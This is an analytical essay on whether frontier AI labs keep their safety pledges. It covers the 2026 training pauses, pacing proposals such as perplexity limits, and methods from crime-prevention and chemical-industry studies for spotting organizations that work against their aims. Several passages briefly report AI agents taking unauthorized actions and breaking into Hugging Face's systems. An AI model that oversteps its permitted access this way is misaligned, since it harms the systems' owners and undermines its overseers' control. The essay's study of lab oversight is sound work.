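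Under zero data retention, an AI company doesn't store its business customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects confidential information but makes misuse harder to investigate. Anthropic's 2024 plan for ASL-3 safeguards included scanning past conversations for threats that faster filters had missed. By April 2026 the company had completed an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. It decided to drop zero data retention, then reversed the decision. Zarkesh cites the reversal as a case of safety policy giving way to competitive pressure. That may be right, but some customers have strong privacy reasons for wanting zero data retention, so losing them would not have been only a commercial matter.

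OpenAI made a more easily measured promise in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged the effort, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it anything close to 20 percent.

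This is the clearest case of decoupling in the table. OpenAI got credit for announcing the pledge, never publicly withdrew it, and published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it was kept. People learned of the gap between pledge and practice because former staff talked. The wording also left room for dispute. The pledge covered the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the amount promised would have been a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more, and OpenAI could have said that most of it would come later in the four years.

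The history of OpenAI's nonprofit control is more mixed. When OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit in charge and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would have given up control, and said it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final arrangement that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26 percent of its shares, but investors' returns were no longer capped.

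The promise about control survived in some form, but the promise about money didn't. The attorneys general protected the promise about control, since they could have gone to court over a charity's assets. Nobody had comparable power over the Superalignment team's computing budget or Anthropic's promise to pause.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Of all OpenAI's promises, this one would require the biggest sacrifice, but OpenAI has never had to act on it. OpenAI can easily argue that Anthropic doesn't qualify, though it might seem to, because a company selling shares to the public isn't the kind of project OpenAI had in mind.

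### What the pauses of 2026 cost

A company's sacrifices for safety also deserve scrutiny, because they can be smaller than they look. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In August it paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra. Axios called this perhaps the first public case of a lab slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the training pause lasted two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Astra was on sale by early September, according to Axios.

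OpenAI had some selfish reasons to pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom said that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had already gone. The article also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework while it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level of danger, a pattern familiar from Anthropic. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers the company now faced were still hypothetical.

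That same month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. On September 1 it disclosed that it had paused some training after its agents took unauthorized actions. For several weeks it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The pause probably overlapped with the August statement. If so, Anthropic was more careful in practice than in its public statements, the reverse of what one would expect from Meyer and Rowan.

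Anthropic also announced that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the moves began in April, so they can't have started as a response to incidents that came to light in July. Each team could return once it met certain security goals. The transfer was substantial but temporary, and it mostly delayed new product features.

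Anthropic's later transfers affected frontier development more directly. Over the autumn it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security from the teams that make models more capable, with no return date. On November 30 it said it was moving more than 100 others. That is about 2 percent of its 5,300 employees but must be a much larger share of those teams.

Amodei announced on the same day that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it and that it would continue if he wasn't satisfied by January. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Anthropic has delayed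 its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Amodei wanted other companies to do the same.

The delay is small compared with Anthropic's own recent acceleration. At the doubled pace that METR found at the company, a year brings 104 weeks of progress by the old standard, and stopping all work for six weeks would still leave 92. Anthropic didn't stop all work, either. In a footnote quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Amodei said that smaller experiments would continue and make up "some (but far from all) of the delay."

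The six-week delay is large compared with Anthropic's lead. Its closest American rivals are at most a few months behind, so the delay could use up much or even all of that lead if OpenAI doesn't slow down too. This is evidence against the strongest version of goal displacement, in which a lab would never knowingly risk its position. The decision didn't hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a single day's rise so soon after an offering could have many causes.

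Outsiders can't easily check that the pause changed anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would surely blow the whistle on a fake pause. Internal schedules from before the decision would show whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans, and METR's staff at the company may be able to see them.

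Steven Adler told Nolan that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." Anthropic chose when to begin its delay and will choose when to end it. It therefore gives up less than it would have under the pause it promised in 2023, which could have lasted as long as the company's safeguards were inadequate.

### Competing ways to slow the frontier

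By late 2026 both companies were asking for limits that would also bind their rivals. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, prevent models above certain capability thresholds from going ahead without matching safeguards, and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

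As part of the speed limit, Amodei recommends that the law require companies to wait at least 60 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. If each model helps to build the next, this would allow at most about six generations a year, however fast AI becomes at research. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would allow 26. The difference fits the company's argument that rules burden a company more when its rivals don't follow them. The obvious weakness of a waiting period is that a company can keep doing research with its previous model.

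OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting how good a model gets during pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a text has N word fragments, and the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

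and its perplexity is e^L. A lower number means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37 to 47 percent. Labs would agree not to cross a given loss until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough.

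Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the approach on November 30. They proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost." (Either this was a second pause or they dated the August one differently.)

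Pretraining loss has advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observed that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss, and can reveal a sudden change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 would take more than ten years at the old rate and about a year and a half at the new one.

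Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, welcoming the idea of shared measures, and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability, and Lorica gives 149 for o3, whose loss is also similar. If labs could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which both companies had blamed for their agents' misbehavior that summer. As with the hardware overhang, where the worry is about stockpiled chips, labs could also develop better training methods while they waited and use them once the limit rose.

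*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), by Ivanov, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the frontier labs are similar, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be valuable. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply exactly to frontier labs, especially if they shifted their effort to whatever the limit didn't restrict.

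Zarkesh warned that each lab would prefer the measure that suits it, and the evidence for this is mixed. A limit on loss would leave OpenAI free to pursue reinforcement learning, where its o1 and o3 made large gains. But it would also restrict pretraining just as OpenAI's progress there has sped up, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that publishing the figures hurt the company. Anthropic already has evaluators inside, so a law requiring them would burden it little and its rivals more. But a waiting period on AI-assisted research would most affect the labs where AI speeds up research most, and METR's finding suggests that Anthropic would be badly affected.

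The leader also has an interest in slowing everyone down, because it stays in front if the whole race slows evenly. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argued that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz seized on that admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). It also matters for Michels' question, because if Anthropic could do much of the same good from second place, its staff have less reason to treat first place as essential to safety.

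The companies' technical arguments can be judged separately from their motives. Kaplan is right that the two companies' loss figures aren't comparable, because each tests its models on its own private code. An outside group could fix this by testing every lab's models on a secret collection of text and scoring them per character, so that differences in how labs divide text into tokens wouldn't matter. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it requires a second limit, on what finished models can do, and Anthropic's experience with its RSP shows how difficult it is to tell when a model has crossed such a limit.

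## How to detect an organization working against its aim

A company can make AI safer or more dangerous whether or not it keeps its promises, so its record of keeping them can't show whether it is working against its aim. Researchers in other fields have found well-meant programs that did harm or failed to help, sometimes while the people in them were sure they were doing good. Two of the best-known cases come from crime prevention and one from the chemical industry.

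### A coin toss in Massachusetts

In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a Harvard professor of medicine and social ethics, wanted to know whether a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. His committee recruited 650 boys from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, from physical health to discipline at home, and sorted them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. The counselor visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored the boy, took him on trips and advised his family. The other boy got no special help. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942, but the staff dropped both boys in a pair together, so the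 two groups stayed comparable.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were middle-aged. In 1978 she reported that 42 percent of the men who had had counselors had been convicted of a serious crime, died early, or suffered from alcoholism or serious mental illness, compared with 32 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty.

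Yet *Is Counselling Useful?* (Ring, 1995) reports that about two-thirds of the counseled men said the program had helped them, and that most remembered their counselors fondly. Some of them may have been right, but no man could know how he would have turned out without a counselor. The 253 men whom the coin toss left without counselors showed roughly how the counseled men would have turned out without the program.

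The harm is hard to see in any single measure. Ring reports that 72 of the counseled men had juvenile records, compared with 67 of the others, and 49 had committed serious crimes as adults, compared with 42. The counseled men did slightly better on minor adult crime. McCord's clearest result came from combining outcomes, so a skeptic can fairly ask how she chose which to combine. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* lists further measures on which the counseled men did worse, such as heart trouble and job satisfaction, and none on which they clearly did better.

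One of the findings has since weakened, because Welsh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups when they checked death records 72 years after the program ended. Their estimate for death before 40 is consistent with anything from about half the normal risk to more than double, so it doesn't rule out harm either. McCord's best guess at the cause was that the boys had been a bad influence on one another. She could detect the harm even if that guess was wrong, because random assignment can reveal an effect that nobody can yet explain.

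### Prison visits

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in New Jersey began lecturing visiting teenagers about prison, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder, to frighten them away from crime. A television documentary about the program, *Scared Straight*, reported in 1979 that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards. More than 30 places copied the idea. The film gave no estimate of how many similar teenagers would have stayed out of trouble without a visit.

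*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) collected nine trials of prison visits, with 946 young people. Researchers had assigned participants, at random or by alternation, either to visit a prison or not to. Seven of the trials had usable figures on reoffending, and their combined results imply that a visit multiplied the odds of a new offense by about 1.64. If 30 percent of teenagers would have reoffended without a visit, about 41 percent would reoffend after one.

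The New Jersey trial had the most dramatic result: 41 percent of the visitors committed new offenses, compared with 11 percent of the others. It was also the most flawed, because three of the eleven agencies that sent teenagers didn't follow the random assignment. The other six trials still give a figure of about 1.47, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Attitudes were a poor guide to behavior, and an official who had only the attitude surveys would have expanded both the California and Illinois programs. In California, the visitors scored better than the others on all eight measures of attitude, but police arrested 81 percent of them within a year and only 67 percent of the others. In Illinois, the teenagers, parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported the visits, but police had new contact with 17 percent of the visitors and 12 percent of the others, a difference that could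 be due to chance.

The prison visits continued even after research found that they did harm. The earliest trial, in Michigan in 1967, found that 43 percent of the visitors reoffended, compared with 17 percent of those who didn't visit, and its report barely discussed the result. Decades later, a new series about prison visits became the most popular program in the history of the cable channel A&E. The visits are cheap, they appeal to people who want to get tough on crime, and they give inmates a way to contribute. None of these advantages depends on the extra crime, so the feedback Elster asked for is missing.

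### Members and non-members

Researchers cannot choose at random which companies have founders who fear AI. The third case is more useful here because its researchers could not use random assignment either.

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell. The American industry's trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. Members agreed to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress, and for the first decade the association expelled nobody for failing.

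In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using ten years of emissions reports from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The second finding is weaker, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company. This was partly because that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that membership hadn't helped. Later estimates of air pollution from individual plants also suggested that it hadn't, and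 several put members' pollution 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been without membership.

After 1990, non-members of Responsible Care began cutting their emissions faster, but members did not. A before-and-after comparison would have hidden this and made the program look like a great success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. One interpretation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care helped most outside its membership, by drawing public attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members underestimates the program. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has the same problem. If Anthropic's example has made OpenAI more careful, the two companies will look more alike, and Anthropic will seem to have achieved less than it did. If Anthropic has made OpenAI faster, the comparison won't show that either.

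The study was possible because federal law had required plants to report their emissions since 1987, before the program began, whether or not they later joined. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. They also warned that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen," because companies that sign the same code look alike from outside. Twelve AI companies with similar-looking safety policies may be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

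Defenders of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the program had since replaced its old codes and added compulsory security measures with outside verification. The reform was sensible, but checking a plant's security doesn't show whether the plant pollutes less. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which seems to have worked better because a government regulator could act on the institute's findings. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

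### A procedure for AI organizations

An investigator should first write down the organization's aim and choose a measure of it that the organization doesn't control. McCord had court and medical records, and King and Lenox had reports required by law. For Anthropic, the number of safety papers would be a poor measure, for much the same reason as the attitude scores in California. A better one is the time from when a model first shows a dangerous ability to when outside testers can no longer get past the safeguards against it. The investigator should also record outcomes that nobody is worried about yet. Cabot set out to prevent delinquency, but much of the harm appeared in the men's health and drinking.

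Next comes the question of who gains and who loses from each effect, and whether the lab depends on the people who gain.

The hardest step is to estimate what would have happened without the organization. For the smaller organizations, random assignment is a practical way to do this. A funder with more good applicants than money could choose by lottery among those it ranks about equally, then find out where everyone in the lottery works five years later. With 250 people in each group, a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who work on making models more capable would be about as clear as McCord's result. A career adviser with a waiting list could do the same.

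How AI would have developed without the frontier labs is mostly guesswork, so estimates of how much they sped it up range from days to years. A law requiring every large developer to report the same figures, such as its spending on safety, its security incidents and the dates of its training runs, would come closest to making King and Lenox's method possible. The law would have to cover companies with no safety policy, and reporting would have to begin before the change under study. It is too late to collect a baseline from before most companies adopted safety policies, but companies that haven't yet let evaluators inside could still provide one for studying the effect of evaluators.

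The investigator then has to trace the feedback loop, if there is one, and compare it with at least four other explanations of the same record. The organization may be bad at its job, or the job may be too hard for anyone. Its leaders may never have meant what they said. Or there may be a selection effect, in which people who fear AI join the labs where the danger is already greatest, as dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, and then appear to have caused the danger.

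| Explanation | Budgets | Hiring | Releases | Response to criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm helps to keep the organization going | Safety spending grows mainly where it also helps sales or recruiting | Worried people join, and those who come to doubt the strategy leave | Speed up when a rival gets close | Dwells on how reckless rivals are |
| Plain failure | Enough money for safety, badly spent | Poor managers and high turnover | Mistakes in both directions, including some that lose sales | Admits errors and corrects them |
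| A hard task | Safety spending rises with little to show for it | Seeks out skilled critics | Wait when test results are bad | Agrees about the danger and asks for help |
| Hypocrisy | Safety spending follows publicity | Safety staff have no say in decisions | Go ahead whatever the tests find | Silences critics, and private messages contradict public ones |
| Selection | Little change after worried people arrive | Worried people join labs that already lead | Little change after worried people arrive | Much the same as before they arrived |

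Several of these explanations may be partly true, and a single fact rarely fits only one row. Evan Hubinger's public agreement with a departing critic fits the hard-task row well and the hypocrisy row badly, but it is also compatible with a harm that keeps the organization going. Selection alone can't easily explain OpenAI's early years, when safety researchers already there pushed for larger models. Selection better explains why worried people work at Anthropic now.

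### Evidence that separates explanations

There is only one Anthropic to study, so an investigator has to work somewhat like a detective, using a method political scientists call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning facts from within a single case that help to decide between explanations. Collier treats each piece of evidence as a test and classifies it by whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

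Suppose the claim is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it would give up any safeguard that threatened its position. This can be true only if its leaders believed that rivals were close, so records showing that they thought they were years ahead would refute it. Collier calls this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable. Anthropic's leaders did say that rivals were close, so the claim passes. This adds little support for the claim, since leaders who revised the promise in good faith would have believed the same thing.

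A smoking-gun test, by contrast, looks for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as a memo in which the leaders agreed that the promise still made AI safer but dropped it anyway to keep up. Failing to find such a memo would prove little, because people seldom write such things down. Altman's email about DeepMind's counteroffers, a court exhibit from Musk's lawsuit, is a smoking gun for the narrower claim that rivalry drove up pay. It does not show whether rivalry made AI more dangerous.

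Most of the public evidence is weaker than either kind. The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its research threshold, for example, is what Collier calls a straw in the wind, meaning evidence that slightly favors one explanation without ruling any out. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, which a complete and candid set of minutes might do. Collier cautions against treating the four types rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends combining them with probabilities.

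#### How far a dropped pledge should move anyone

The probabilities come from Bayes' theorem, which gives the right amount by which to change one's mind. Let C be the hypothesis that competition governs the company's conduct, so that it drops any safeguard that threatens its position. Let S be the hypothesis that its revisions are sincere, so that it drops only safeguards it no longer believes in. Treat these as the only two possibilities for now. After seeing evidence E, the probability of C should be

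P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(S) × P(E | S)]

Suppose somebody starts out thinking that C has a probability of 0.4. A company governed by competition would drop a pledge of this kind with probability 0.8, and a sincere one with probability 0.5, because sincere companies also find that early policies don't work. Then

P(C | E) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 0.52

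The dropped pledge moves this person from thinking C somewhat unlikely to thinking it about as likely as not. That is a much smaller shift than the public reaction to Anthropic's policy change would suggest. Every calculation in the next table starts from 0.4. All of the probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if competition governs | Probability if revisions are sincere | Belief in C afterwards |
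| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dropped pledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| The same, if sincere companies rarely drop pledges | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| A memo admitting that the pledge still made AI safer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| A thorough search that finds no such memo | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| A voluntary delay that costs the company its lead | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Comparing the first two rows shows where critics and defenders probably disagree. Both may accept that a company obsessed with winning would drop its pledge, but they differ on how often an honest company would do the same. They could look for evidence in how hospitals, airlines or nuclear operators revise their safety rules when no competitor is pressing them.

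Several dropped pledges are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as it seems. Three independent cases like the first row would raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.73, but pledges that the same leaders drop in the same rewrite aren't independent, so the second and third add little. A critic who searches for broken promises will find some whichever hypothesis is true, so the resulting list should hardly change anyone's mind. To get useful evidence, the critic has to list all the company's promises first and then count how many it kept.

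The two hypotheses also overlap more than the formula allows. Anthropic said that pausing alone would do no good, and a company could sincerely believe this partly because it is convenient.

### What the available evidence is worth

Internal documents are the best evidence of what leaders wanted, provided the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Since Musk's lawsuit, any executive at a frontier lab knows that an email may end up in court, and a careful one will say the most revealing things aloud instead. Finding no incriminating memo from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than finding none from 2016.

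The court exhibits also cover OpenAI far better than the other companies. They record how its founders talked about rivals and money, and nothing comparable exists for Anthropic's founding. This difference exists mainly because OpenAI's founders were sued, but a reader of both histories could easily take it as evidence that they were more competitive. METR's reports from inside Anthropic fill part of the gap, but Anthropic chooses what to redact.

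Former employees have seen things that no outsider has, but they are not a random sample of the staff. People who leave in protest are more critical than those who stay, and those who stay own shares and have a reason to think well of their work. The two crime-prevention studies suggest that both groups are better witnesses to what happens inside an organization than to its effects. Participants could accurately describe what their counselors or the inmates did, but they were a poor guide to whether the program worked. Likewise, Zarkesh is a good witness to how hard it was at Anthropic to defend a decision that risked falling behind. He is much less able to judge whether Anthropic has sped up the race, and the same is true of a loyal colleague who believes it hasn't.

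An outside group could reduce this bias by interviewing everyone who leaves a lab, whatever their reason, and asking them the same questions about specific events. If most people who left to have children or move to another city described the same pressure that Zarkesh did, his account would be much stronger. The people interviewed would need protection from non-disparagement clauses.

Investors' reactions can help test for the feedback loop, but they are almost no evidence of whether a lab does harm. If shareholders keep a lab racing, its share price should fall when it announces a delay. Anthropic's rose on the day of its announcement, which is weak evidence against this, but investors may have taken the delay to mean that regulators would stay away or that rivals would slow down too. A proper test would subtract the same day's movement in other technology shares and repeat the comparison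 over many announcements, which will take years to accumulate.

A company's statements are most useful when they go against its interest. Hubinger's admission about the missing alignment plan is stronger evidence than repeated assurances about safeguards.

### Tripwires

McCord's finding took more than thirty years, and the two earlier follow-ups did not detect it. An organization that expects powerful AI within a few years cannot wait that long. It could instead publish in advance what it would accept as a sign that it was making things worse, who would check for that sign, and what it would do in response. The thresholds here are only examples.

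| Organization | Sign of trouble | Who checks | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier lab that says it doesn't want to speed up progress | Its model is the best available for more than 90 days in a year | An independent testing group | It delays its next large training run by as many days as it went over |
| Frontier lab | It weakens more than a quarter of its costly pledges within two years | An outside group with a complete list | A public review, with evidence from staff |
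| Frontier lab that says it races because rivals are reckless | Its main rivals accept a slowdown that outsiders can verify | Evaluators inside each company | It joins within 30 days |
| Evaluator | Nothing it finds changes a company's plans for two years | An auditor with access to its records | It stops letting companies cite its tests |
| Funder | People who won its grant lottery are ten points likelier than those who lost to work on capabilities | An outside researcher | It ends that grant program |

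The third of these is the most direct test of competitive altruism. A lab that races only because its rivals are careless should find it easy to say in advance what those rivals would have to do for it to stop racing. If it can't name anything, or keeps adding conditions as rivals meet them, Zarkesh's suspicion about convenient objections becomes more plausible.

An organization can also remove a tripwire as it gets close to crossing it, as Anthropic did with its research threshold. A rule that changes take effect only after six months' notice would prevent the organization from doing this under pressure, as long as somebody outside could enforce the rule. That might be a trustee, a large donor or, for a public company, the evaluator, through a contract. The drawback is that a threshold that turns out to make no sense would also stay in force for six months, which is a long time in AI.

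If an organization has ten tripwires, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year. A single alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, and the strongest response should require two or more. Companies will also learn to stay just inside a threshold. A lab could keep its time at the top under 90 days by withholding its best model from the public, while using that model internally to build the next one. The testing group would need access to unreleased models to notice this.

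Individual employees could do something similar with less effort, to guard against the motivated reasoning that Zarkesh described. A new recruit at a lab could list on the first day the company decisions that would be reason enough to resign, and give a sealed copy to a friend who works elsewhere. The friend would open it every year and ask which of them had happened.
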